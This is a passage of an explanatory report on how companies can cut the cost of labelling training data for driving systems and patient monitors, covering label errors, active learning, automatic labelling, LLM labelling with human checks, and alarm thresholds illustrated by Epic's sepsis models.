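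The researchers paid €22,500 for 5,000 hours of work across four collections at €4.50 an hour, which came to about 10 cents per object. These figures exclude the time of the experts who checked the work.

Software can suggest where to look for label errors. The simplest method the researchers tested worked best. It ran a detector over the pictures and listed confident detections that had no matching label. In KITTI, 57 percent of the suggestions were real label errors, and they covered 62 percent of all the errors. In Cityscapes the figures were 28 and 44 percent. Checking such a list is much cheaper than relabelling every picture, but it misses many errors, which are likely to be the ones that are also difficult for detectors.

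### When doctors disagree

A careful person can usually find the right label for a street picture, but doctors often disagree about the right label for a medical image. Researchers have studied this disagreement closely for diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage caused by diabetes. A grader looks at a photograph of the retina and decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist.

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between two people. It is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, two graders of photographs from community screening had a kappa of 0.60 on which patients to refer. If each grader referred 20 percent of patients, they would agree on 68 percent by chance, and a kappa of 0.60 would mean that they agreed on about 87 percent.

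The screening programme used arbitration to settle the final grade. The first grader's kappa with the final grades was 0.66 and the second grader's was 0.84. A company that had bought only the first grader's labels would have had a noticeably different data set. The label a patient receives can therefore depend heavily on who grades first. These figures don't prove that the arbitrated grades were right, since there was no independent test of the disease.

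Doctors also disagree about whether a photograph is good enough to grade. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, the share of photographs that readers called ungradable ranged from 3 to 27 percent. If a company drops ungradable photographs from its training data, a strict reader may remove many difficult cases of the kind the software will later have to grade.

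There is still no single way to decide which label is correct. The test of one commercial product, *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy*, used a majority vote of three ophthalmologists. A study in Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, had two trained optometrists grade each patient and called in a senior retina specialist only when they disagreed. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* relied on one ophthalmologist with more than 15 years' experience. A single expert is the cheapest of these options, but researchers cannot tell how often a second expert would have disagreed.

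The Liberian arrangement makes good use of a scarce specialist. Suppose each optometrist is right 90 percent of the time and the specialist 98 percent. If the optometrists' mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18 percent of patients, whom the specialist then grades. The final grades are 98.6 percent accurate, better than a vote of three optometrists. If half of each optometrist's mistakes are shared, accuracy falls to about 94.5 percent. Most of the remaining errors are cases where both optometrists chose the same wrong grade. The specialist never sees these cases, so a more expensive specialist would hardly help. Showing the specialist some of the cases on which the optometrists agreed would at least reveal the problem.

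### Errors in the test labels

Wrong labels in a test set give a company a wrong measurement of its model's accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, suppose the model is right with probability a, the test labels are right with probability q, and their errors are independent. The model's measured accuracy is then:

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

With test labels that are 95 percent accurate, a model that is right 99 percent of the time scores 94.1 percent. A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time makes one-tenth as many errors but scores 94.9 percent. A company could easily mistake that difference for chance and decide that the better model isn't worth its price.

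Independent labeling errors make a good model look worse than it is. Errors shared by the training and test labels are more dangerous because they hide a bad model's mistakes. If the same annotation firm fails to label scooter riders in both the training and the test pictures, a model that ignores them loses no points on the test.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* shows how large the effect can be. The researchers trained three detectors on KITTI's original labels and also tested general detectors that can search for objects named in text. They scored every detector out of 100 against both the original labels and the new ones. The metric was mean average precision, as in the driving startup's target, in a version that also rewards tight boxes.

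| Detector | Trained on KITTI's labels? | Score, original labels | Score, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |

An engineer using KITTI's original labels would have chosen RT-DETR-L by a wide margin, while the new labels put Grounding DINO first. Missing small objects explain only part of the change, since RT-DETR-L's score on large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4. The researchers think training had fitted the detectors to the original labels. Some of that may be harmless, such as copying the way the first annotators drew boxes. KITTI was the extreme case. On COCO, the best detector's score fell only from 56.9 to 52.1, and it remained the best.

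Test sets are much smaller than training sets, so a company can afford better labels for them. It can also save money by having experts review only the cases where the model's answer differs from the label. If 1 percent of the labels in a test set of 10,000 pictures are wrong and the model makes ten mistakes, the experts would review about 110 pictures.

This shortcut has the same weakness as calling in a specialist only for disagreements. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a national screening study, compared software with the graders who normally read the photographs. Where the two agreed on the severity and no specialist had reviewed the image, the researchers took the shared grade as correct, so any disease that both missed in those images counted as a correct grade for both. A company can estimate how often this happens by having specialists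 regrade a random sample of the agreed cases without seeing the earlier answers.

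## Which methods cut labelling cost, and what accuracy do they give up?

A company can also try to use fewer human labels. Several methods replace some of them with something cheaper, such as computation, unlabelled recordings or another model's answers. Researchers usually report how many labels a method saves and how much average accuracy it loses. For a safety-critical system, it also matters which road users or patients the lost accuracy affects.

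### Letting the model choose what to label

In active learning, people label a small batch of examples and train a first model on it. The model then scores each unlabelled example by how useful its label is likely to be. People label the highest-scoring ones, engineers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The Seoul team that built the eye-disease detector ran eight rounds.

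The most common score is uncertainty. If a detector rates an object as 51 percent likely to be a pedestrian and 49 percent likely to be a post, labelling that object will improve the detector more than labelling one it already classifies with 99 percent confidence. Other scores favour variety, so that people don't label a hundred nearly identical pictures of one street.

*Similarity-as-Evidence* (2026) tested active learning on ten collections of medical images with a labelling budget of 20 percent. Average accuracy was 68.0 percent when the labelled images were chosen at random and 82.6 percent with the full method. The last four points of that gain came from a step that corrects the model's overconfidence. Active learning fails when a model is confident but wrong about something unfamiliar. If a detector classifies every wheelchair user as a cyclist with 99 percent confidence, those pictures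 will get low priority for labelling in every round, so nobody will label them.

The benefit of active learning also depends on how a company would otherwise choose what to label. *nnActive* (2025) compared methods for choosing which small blocks of three-dimensional medical scans people should label by outlining organs and other structures. Every active-learning method beat purely random selection, which often picked blocks without the relevant structures. But a simple rule that spent two-thirds of the labelling budget on blocks around those structures did better than most of the active-learning methods. Only one method beat the rule more often than it lost to it, and only slightly.

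*Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) reports a newer method with more consistent gains on the same benchmark, although they can be small on a single collection. A company should probably try a simple rule first, such as drawing most of its random sample from pictures that contain people.

### A smaller loss for cars than for pedestrians

*Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested active learning on cameras fixed above roads and junctions, which can show a driving system what is around a corner. The detector uses a single image to estimate the position and size of every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. The full training set had 246,500 labelled objects, and the researchers limited each selection method to 32,000, or 13 percent.

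Their own method avoids the most uncertain pictures. Even experts struggle to judge the distance to a remote or half-hidden object from a single view, so labelling such pictures can be a poor use of money. The method first selects pictures in which the detector is confident about distances. From those it picks a set that balances the three classes, then favours moderately unfamiliar layouts. One rival method, which selected pictures by uncertainty, scored 44 out of 100 on vehicles, compared with 51 for random selection.

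The table gives scores at the middle of three difficulty levels.

| Share of labels | Selection | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Random | 43.9 | 13.3 | 30.6 | 29.3 |
| 3% | Mao and colleagues' method | 49.9 | 10.7 | 32.4 | 31.0 |
| 13% | Random | 51.4 | 13.2 | 38.7 | 34.4 |
| 13% | Mao and colleagues' method | 56.0 | 17.5 | 41.5 | 38.3 |
| 100% | All labels | 61.3 | 21.6 | 42.3 | 41.7 |

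Mao and colleagues write that with 13 percent of the labels their method reached 86 percent of full performance on vehicles, 67 percent on pedestrians and 79 percent on cyclists. Percentages calculated from their own scores are higher, at 89 to 92 percent for vehicles, 81 to 84 percent for pedestrians and 76 to 99 percent for cyclists across the three difficulty levels. On either set of figures, performance fell more for pedestrians than for vehicles. The average in the table is 92 percent of its full value, although the loss for pedestrians is nearly a fifth.

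With 3 percent of the labels, the method raised the average score by 1.7 points but lowered the pedestrian score by 2.6. An engineer who looked only at the average would have chosen the detector that was worse at finding pedestrians. Part of the drop in the pedestrian score may be chance, because that score rose and fell by about two points under random selection as the labelling budget grew.

The finished detector still missed distant vehicles and half-hidden pedestrians and cyclists. The method postpones labelling such scenes, which may have contributed, but a single camera also gives little information about them. Even with every label, the pedestrian score was only 21.6, so a company that needed to protect pedestrians would probably have to add sensors as well as labels. The selection rule still affected accuracy, since removing its class-balancing step lowered the score by more than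 four points for cyclists and two for pedestrians.

### Learning from the model's own labels

In semi-supervised learning, engineers train a model on a few human labels and then use it to label the remaining examples. They usually keep only its confident answers, called pseudo-labels, and retrain on these and the human labels. The extra examples can teach the model something new because they show familiar objects in more positions, lighting and weather. But confident mistakes also become training labels, and the next model learns to repeat them.

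In *MotionSync*, Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) measured the effects on labelling cost and accuracy using driving recordings. They trained a detector to draws three-dimensional boxes around road users, using pseudo-labels from software that tracks each object from one moment to the next. The results below are for Waymo's public data, with scores out of 100.

| Human labels | Labels for the remaining recordings | Score | Share of full performance |
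|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None needed | 67.4 | 100% |
| 50% | Refined tracks | 66.6 | 98.8% |
| 25% | Refined tracks | 65.3 | 96.9% |
| 10% | Refined tracks | 62.4 | 92.6% |
| 10% | Unrefined tracks | 59.1 | 87.7% |
| 10% | None | 53.6 | 79.5% |

With 10 percent of the human labels, the unrefined tracks added 5.5 points. But retraining the tracker's adjustable parts on its own unrefined tracks lowered its tracking score slightly, by around one point. These tracks often broke off or jumped from one object to another, and retraining on them made the tracker worse at predicting motion.

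### Labelling a recording after the drive

The refined tracks in the table come from automatic labelling, in which a slower, stronger system supplies the labels for a faster one. A car has to react using only what its sensors have recorded so far, but a labelling system can take much longer and use the whole recording, including what happened next. If a cyclist disappears behind a van and comes out on the other side, the labelling system can work out where the cyclist was in between.

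MotionSync refines its tracks in three main steps. It first works backwards through the recording, using later observations to correct each object's estimated position, size and direction. It then fills gaps in the tracks, but discards any path that would need an impossible acceleration. Finally, it uses laser measurements to remove "ghosts", such as part of a wall mistaken for a pedestrian.

Refinement added 3.3 points with 10 percent human labels, far more than the 0.3-point variation between training runs. Raising the human share from 10 to 25 percent added another 2.9 points, so both the quality of the automatic labels and the number of human labels mattered at the 10 percent budget. Ahuja and colleagues, however, conclude that the quality of the automatic labels limited the detector's performance, not the number of human labels.

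A quarter of the human labels was enough to reach 96.9 percent of full performance on Waymo's data and 96.4 percent on nuScenes, another driving dataset. This is strong evidence that automatic labelling can save a great deal of human work. It is less clear how much of the 96.9 percent comes from the automatic labels, because the comparison with human labels alone used 10 percent of the human labels rather than a quarter. The ghost-removal step also needs a network trained on additional human labels, so the total saving is somewhat less than three-quarters.

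The Waymo scores are averages over three classes of object. Using a quarter of the human labels instead of all of them lowered the average by 2.1 points. If the whole drop came from one class, that class's score would have fallen by 6.3 points. Given the roadside result, a company should check the pedestrian score before relying on the average.

Automatic labelling fails when the labeller misses the same objects as the learner. Ahuja and colleagues point out that refinement cannot create detections the system never made. If the software never detects a person lying in the road, it has no track to refine, and the new detector trains on recordings in which that person counts as background.

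### Choosing how much the machine labels

A company that mixes human and automatic labels has to decide how many of each to use. Qiu, Chintalapudi and Govindan (2023), in *MCAL*, treated this as a cost problem. Their method labels a whole collection for the lowest total cost while keeping the share of wrong labels below a limit. The total cost is:

C = (N − S)·h + T

N is the number of examples, S is the number labelled by the model, h is the price of a human label and T is the cost of training the model. If the model mislabels a share e of the S examples, and human labels are assumed to be always right, the share of wrong labels in the whole collection is (S/N)·e. This share has to stay below the limit, which was 5 percent in the main experiments.

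People first label a random test set, typically 5 percent of the collection, and another 1 percent for training. The method ranks the model's answers by confidence and measures the error rate among the most confident 5 percent, 10 percent and so on. It fits curves that predict how these error rates will fall with more training labels, and uses them to find the cheapest mix of human and model labels. People then label another batch, and the method retrains the model and repeats the search. When a further batch would raise the total cost, the model labels the examples it is most confident about and people label the rest.

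Training costs can use up much of the money saved on labelling. Each round retrains the model on all the labels collected so far, so with a fixed batch size the total training cost grows roughly with the square of the number of labels. Larger batches reduce the number of rounds, but also the number of examples the model can label reliably.

| Collection | Labelled by the machine | Wrong labels overall | Cost by hand | Reported cost with MCAL |
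|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 85% | 4.0% | $2,800 | $400 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 65% | 2.4% | $2,400 | $792 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 10% | 0.4% | $2,400 | $1,698 |

Qiu and colleagues report savings of 86, 67 and 29 percent. The 29 percent figure, for CIFAR-100, doesn't fit their formula. If the machine labelled only 10 percent of the images, paying people four cents each to label the other 54,000 would cost $2,160 before any training, so the saving would be less than 10 percent. The other two reported costs are also too low, but only slightly.

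The method saved nothing on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object. The model reached about 80 percent accuracy after training on up to 454,000 images, but it could not label any of the rest within the error limit, so people labelled them all. The researchers stopped such attempts once training had cost 10 percent as much as labelling everything by hand, so a company that tries the method on a task that is too hard risks losing roughly that much.

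These are 2023 results with older models, and a current model could probably label more of the harder collections. Like average accuracy, the error limit can hide failures on a rare group. If one picture in 1,000 shows a wheelchair user, mislabelling all of them would add only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, against a limit of 5. A random test set of 3,000 pictures would include about three wheelchair users, too few to reliably reveal the problem. A company could set a separate limit for each group it needs to protect, but it would need many more test labels for the rare groups.

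### Pretraining on unlabelled heart traces

A model can learn a lot before it gets any labels. In self-supervised pretraining, engineers hide part of each example and train the model to predict it from the rest. To fill in a missing second of a heart trace, the model has to learn the usual shape and rhythm of heartbeats. The engineers then train it on a small set labelled for the intended task. The method suits patient monitoring because hospitals already have millions of recordings but few specialists with time to label them.

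Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, tested eight pretrained models on electrocardiograms, the electrical traces of the heart, and compared them with a strong network trained from scratch. The tests covered 26 tasks from 12 public collections. They estimated how many labelled examples each pretrained model would need to match the accuracy that the network reached with 250 to 1,000. One model pretrained without labels needed 11 to 42 percent as many, and another needed 21 to 40 percent.

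The paper summarises the improvement in label efficiency as 3.3 to 9 times, but those figures are the best results for two of the three models in this test. The three models' lowest results were improvements of only 1.6 to 2.5 times over the baseline.

The tasks closest to bedside monitoring were predicting clinical deterioration, death or admission to intensive care from a trace. With all the training labels available, none of the pretrained models did significantly better on these tasks than the network trained from scratch. Given one patient who went on to deteriorate and one who did not, the network trained from scratch gave the first a higher risk score 86 percent of the time. These results are only indirect evidence about bedside monitors, because the test used short hospital traces from 12 viewpoints, while monitors record continuously from fewer electrodes.

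Other heart studies also found savings. In *SS-DPPN* (2025), a model pretrained on heart sounds did about as well with a quarter of the labels as an ordinary model did with three-quarters. Its advantage shrank with more labels. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) trained more than 120 models on 2.3 million traces and found that self-supervised pretraining transferred to new clinical tasks 7.6 times as efficiently as pretraining on labelled diagnoses, with lower error.

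Pretraining with labels can tie a model too closely to the original task. *ProtoSSL* (2026) found that models pretrained this way did well mainly when the new task had the same diagnoses, while self-supervised models did well on a wider range of tasks. The smallest labelled set in the study had 256 examples, with only one example for many diagnoses. Pretraining can teach a model what heart traces generally look like, but one example is very little to learn a dangerous condition from.

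Pretraining can also fail if the unlabelled recordings come from devices or patients unlike those the system will be used with, though such a mismatch doesn't always do harm. One of the models that Al-Masud and colleagues tested was the best at reading children's heart traces, even though none of the models had been pretrained on any.

### Making examples with a simulator

With synthetic data, a program makes both the examples and their labels, as in the simulated rare events discussed earlier. Companies can also use the method for ordinary cases and in fields other than driving. For example, a mathematical model of the heart and lungs can generate vital signs for a bleeding patient and label them with the moment the bleeding began.

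Holtz and colleagues trained a diffusion planner on simulated demonstrations, without any human driving, and it kept improving as they added more. But they also tested it in simulation, so their results do not measure how much of the improvement would carry over to a real road.

A company can measure this by comparing synthetic examples with real ones. Suppose 10,000 real pictures and 100,000 synthetic ones train a detector that does as well on real roads as one trained on 20,000 real pictures. Ten synthetic pictures have then replaced one real picture. If a real picture costs $5 and a synthetic one costs 10 cents, the company has spent $10,000 to save $50,000. (These figures are illustrative.)

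The next 100,000 synthetic pictures would probably replace fewer real ones, because they come from the same simulator and share its limitations. As with simulated rare events, the method fails when the simulation differs from reality in a way that matters for the task. The company therefore needs real test pictures of each group it wants to protect.

### Language models that label, with people checking

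General-purpose language models that can read images can now do some annotation without task-specific training. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine these models with human checking. One model labels every example, then the same model or another estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. People check the labels most likely to be wrong until the budget runs out, and engineers train the final, smaller model on the resulting labels. In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o did both the labelling and the error estimation.

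The researchers set each human budget equal to GPT-4o's error rate on the task, which is just enough to correct every mistake if the criticism is perfect. The last three columns give the accuracy of the final model.

| Task | Labels people checked | Human labels only | GPT-4o labels only | GPT-4o with human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 11.5% | 88.7% | 81.6% | 88.0% |
| Clothing | 21.8% | 93.0% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
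| Car models | 9.6% | 87.9% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Emotion in text | 18.0% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 81.4% |
| Irony in text | 33.8% | 70.2% | 60.7% | 68.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions about radiology images | 30.2% | 67.8% | 61.0% | 67.7% |

On five of the six tasks, the checked labels came within two points of full human labelling while saving 66 to 90 percent of the human work. The radiology result looks the best but is weak evidence for medical use, because even with human labels the final model answered only about two-thirds of the questions correctly, and guessing would get about half right. We can learn little from it about how much label errors would harm an accurate model.

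Lin and colleagues also varied the human budget. Label quality rose quickly with the first checks, which mostly caught obvious errors, and then levelled off. On most tasks, people had to check every label to remove every error. The final model did not need perfect labels, however. Adding a 10 percent buffer to the original budget nearly closed the gap with full human labelling on four tasks and narrowed it considerably on the other two.

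An example shows why the curve flattens. Suppose a model labels 100,000 pictures and gets 10,000 wrong. People check the 10,000 labels that the critic rated most doubtful and find that 6,000 are wrong. Correcting them raises label accuracy from 90 to 96 percent, whereas checking 10,000 labels at random would have raised it only to 91 percent. The critic rated the other 4,000 errors less doubtful, so people will correct fewer errors in the next 10,000 checks.

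Errors stay hidden when both models make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. The more accurate the models were, the more often their errors matched, even when the models came from different companies.

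Adding more language-model judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. It gives 3.5 for these ten, matching the researchers' figure. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

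A different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built for judging. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of the cheaper models. Lin and colleagues usually got the best results when a different model did the criticism, but self-criticism did nearly as well.

The ACT experiments used models from 2024. Newer models should make fewer labelling errors, so people would have fewer labels to check. But if better models also share more of their errors, a second model judging the labels may miss more of the errors that remain. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

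In the example above, 4,000 errors remain among the 90,000 labels that nobody checked. A random sample of 500 of those labels would contain about 22 errors, enough to reveal the problem cheaply. If wheelchair users appear in only one picture in 1,000, the sample would probably include none, so the company would have to find and check pictures of them separately.

The savings are largest where experts are expensive. We estimated earlier that a doctor's label for a brain image costs $14, so labelling 12,000 images would cost $168,000. If doctors checked only 30 percent of them and each check took as long as a new label, the company would save about $118,000. It could spend part of that on extra labels for the conditions most dangerous to miss.

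### Savings and losses compared

The losses in this table come from different tasks and measures, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | Saving | Measured loss | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning (Mao and colleagues) | 87% of labels | 8–11% of the vehicle score and 16–19% of the pedestrian score; the paper's text implies 14% and 33% | Confident mistakes about unfamiliar objects, which nobody then labels |
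| Semi-supervised learning (Ahuja and colleagues, unrefined tracks) | 90% of labels | 12% of the average score | The model's own mistakes become training labels |
| Automatic labelling (Ahuja and colleagues, refined tracks) | 75% of labels | 3–4% of the average score | Objects that both the labeller and the learner miss |
| Cheapest mix of people and machine (Qiu and colleagues) | Up to 86% of total cost, and nothing on the hardest task | Up to 4% of labels wrong | Errors concentrated in rare groups |
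| Self-supervised pretraining (Al-Masud and colleagues) | 58–89% of labels in small training sets | None at equal accuracy, but no significant gain on acute-care tasks | Too few examples of rare conditions, or recordings unlike those in use |
| Synthetic data (Holtz and colleagues) | Nearly all labelling of the generated examples | Not measured on real roads | Simulation that differs from reality |
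| Language models with human checks (Lin and colleagues) | 66–90% of human labelling | 0.1–3.3 percentage points of accuracy | Errors that the labelling model and its critic share |

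## How accurate must a medical monitor be?

A cheaper labelling method that lowers a patient monitor's accuracy by two percentage points may do little harm or a lot, depending on whether the extra errors are false alarms or missed events. A company therefore has to decide how much worse a missed event is than a false alarm before it can say how good its monitor must be.

### When the alarm should sound

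Suppose a monitor estimates the probability p that a patient is in danger. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed event, both in the same unit, such as dollars. If the monitor sounds the alarm, the expected cost is (1 − p)F, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. If it stays silent, the expected cost is pM. Sounding the alarm is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

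p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. If a miss is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent.

M includes only the harm that an alarm would have prevented. If prompt treatment saves one in five of the patients who would otherwise die, M is about a fifth of the harm of a death. If the doctor has already started treatment, M is close to zero, because an alarm would give the staff no useful information.

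The rule also needs a real probability, but many monitors produce a score that isn't one. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that gives scores from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk. To get a probability, a hospital has to work out from its own records how often patients with each score deteriorate.

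### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 percent of the hours that patients spend on a ward are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the dangerous hours but also sounds a false alarm in 5 percent of the safe ones. In 10,000 hours, it catches 90 of the 100 dangerous hours and sounds 495 false alarms in the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, are true.

The general formula for the share of true alarms is:

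sd/(sd + f(1 − d))

Here d is the share of hours that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous hours that the monitor catches, and f is the share of safe hours in which it sounds an alarm. If 10 percent of hours were dangerous, 67 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be true, but if 0.1 percent were dangerous, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be true.

Catching every dangerous hour would raise the share of alarms that are true from 15 to only 17 percent, whereas halving the false alarms would raise it to 27 percent. A company that wants staff to trust its alarms should therefore spend much of its labelling budget on harmless episodes that look dangerous, such as a loose electrode or a patient brushing their teeth.

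The next table compares this monitor with a more cautious one and with one that never sounds an alarm. Costs are for 10,000 hours, and each false alarm counts as 1.

| Monitor | Dangerous hours caught | Safe hours left silent | Accuracy | Cost if a miss counts as 99 | Cost if a miss counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 95% | 95.0% | 1,485 | 595 |
| Cautious | 70% | 99% | 98.7% | 3,069 | 399 |
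| Silent | 0% | 100% | 99.0% | 9,900 | 1,000 |

When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the most accurate monitor is the worst choice and the least accurate is the best. The cautious monitor is the best choice if a miss is less than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

### The first Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. At least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Early treatment helps, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are also common in other illnesses.

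Epic Systems, which sells electronic patient record systems to hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 past hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7 percent. At the threshold the hospital used, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model caught 33 percent of the sepsis cases, and 12 percent of its alarms were correct, Fierce Healthcare reported. It therefore caught roughly 840 cases, missed 1,700 and raised 6,100 false alarms. It classified about 80 percent of the hospitalizations correctly, while a model that never raised an alarm would have been correct for about 93 percent.

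The researchers also measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Results from one hospital might not hold elsewhere, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later found lower and highly variable scores in outside tests of several Epic tools, including one that predicts general deterioration.

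Part of the problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could just mean that a doctor already suspected an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports a success rate for the model of 87 percent on all the data, 63 percent on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53 percent on data from before they ordered a blood culture. These percentages probably measure how well the model ranked patients, in which case 53 percent is barely better than guessing. A monitor like this can do well in a test and still be of little use, because its alarms come when M is already near zero.

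### Alarm fatigue

Staff who hear many false alarms respond more slowly to later alarms or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. A false alarm takes up a nurse's time and also makes staff less likely to respond to a later true alarm.

This can reverse the choice between the two monitors in the table. About 15 percent of the sensitive monitor's alarms are true, compared with 41 percent of the cautious monitor's. Suppose nurses therefore act on 60 percent of the sensitive monitor's alarms and 90 percent of the cautious monitor's. They would then respond to 54 of the 100 dangerous hours with the sensitive monitor and 63 with the cautious one. The cautious monitor would do better even if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

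*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this partly to alert fatigue and workload. If staff ignored true and false alerts equally often, a model that caught a third of sepsis cases would have prompted a response in about 4 percent of all sepsis cases. The real share may be higher, since nurses can often tell which patients look ill and can treat a patient without acknowledging the alert.

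Results from a rival system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), suggest that more patients die when staff ignore alarms. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS with nurses and intensive-care doctors. In a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, sepsis patients were 18 percent less likely to die when clinicians acted on its alerts, CIDRAP reports. When staff acted within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

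The researchers did not assign patients at random to a fast or slow response, though. Staff may have been slower on overcrowded wards or with patients whose symptoms were confusing, and those patients might have died more often anyway. Estimates of the harm from delay also vary. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality, while CIDRAP says an hour's delay can reduce survival by 8 percent. None of this research counted deaths caused by alarm fatigue. But false alarms could plausibly lead staff to ignore alarms and treat patients late, so a company should count false alarms as a safety risk.

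Muting repeated alerts is a common remedy, but it can hide useful ones. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert from Epic's revised model. The model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, triggered mutes that blocked useful later alerts.

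### The revised model and its rivals

Epic released the revised sepsis model in 2022. Unlike the original, it uses a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. At each system, they compared the two models with thresholds set so that each caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. The revised model did better at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

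| Test | Model | Sepsis cases caught | True alarms | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | Original | 33% | 12% | 7 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Original | 60% | 7–14% | 6–13 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Revised, retrained locally | 60% | 13–26% | 3–7 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Revised, retrained locally | 82% | 11% | 8 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, counted by hospitalization | Revised, general version | 62% | 14.5% | 6 |
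| Tuttle and colleagues, counted by prediction | Revised, general version | not given | 4% | 24 |

The share of true alarms is still low, but that alone does not make the model bad. In the test by Dutta and colleagues, at a Massachusetts hospital group, the alarms were worth having if missing a case was more than about eight times worse than a false alarm. That is easy to believe for a disease that kills so many patients. When alarms are counted by prediction, as in the last row, the threshold rises to 24 times, and fatigue becomes a more serious concern.

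The two counts differ because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. The count by hospitalization uses only a patient's highest score, so ten false alerts for the same person count as one. For the count by prediction, Tuttle and colleagues checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. This count is closer to what a nurse experiences, although it depends on the time window the researchers choose.

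The 60 percent catch rate also excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on the model in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis patients met the definition by the end of that hour, so Wong and colleagues excluded them from the 2026 test. Counting them as missed would lower the catch rate there from 60 to 42 percent. Staff may have recognised many of these patients without the model, since they were already ill when they arrived.

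Accuracy was lower for patients who were harder to assess. In the Massachusetts test, the AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital buying the model for its intensive-care unit would overestimate its accuracy there if it relied on the overall AUC of 0.89.

Accuracy also depended on which official definition of sepsis the researchers used. Among the same 198,494 encounters, one definition gave 5,832 cases, another 3,881 and a third 2,366. The same model had an AUC of 0.89 on the first, 0.85 on the second and 0.94 on the third. Definitions in hospital records can evidently differ as much as doctors' grades of the same image.

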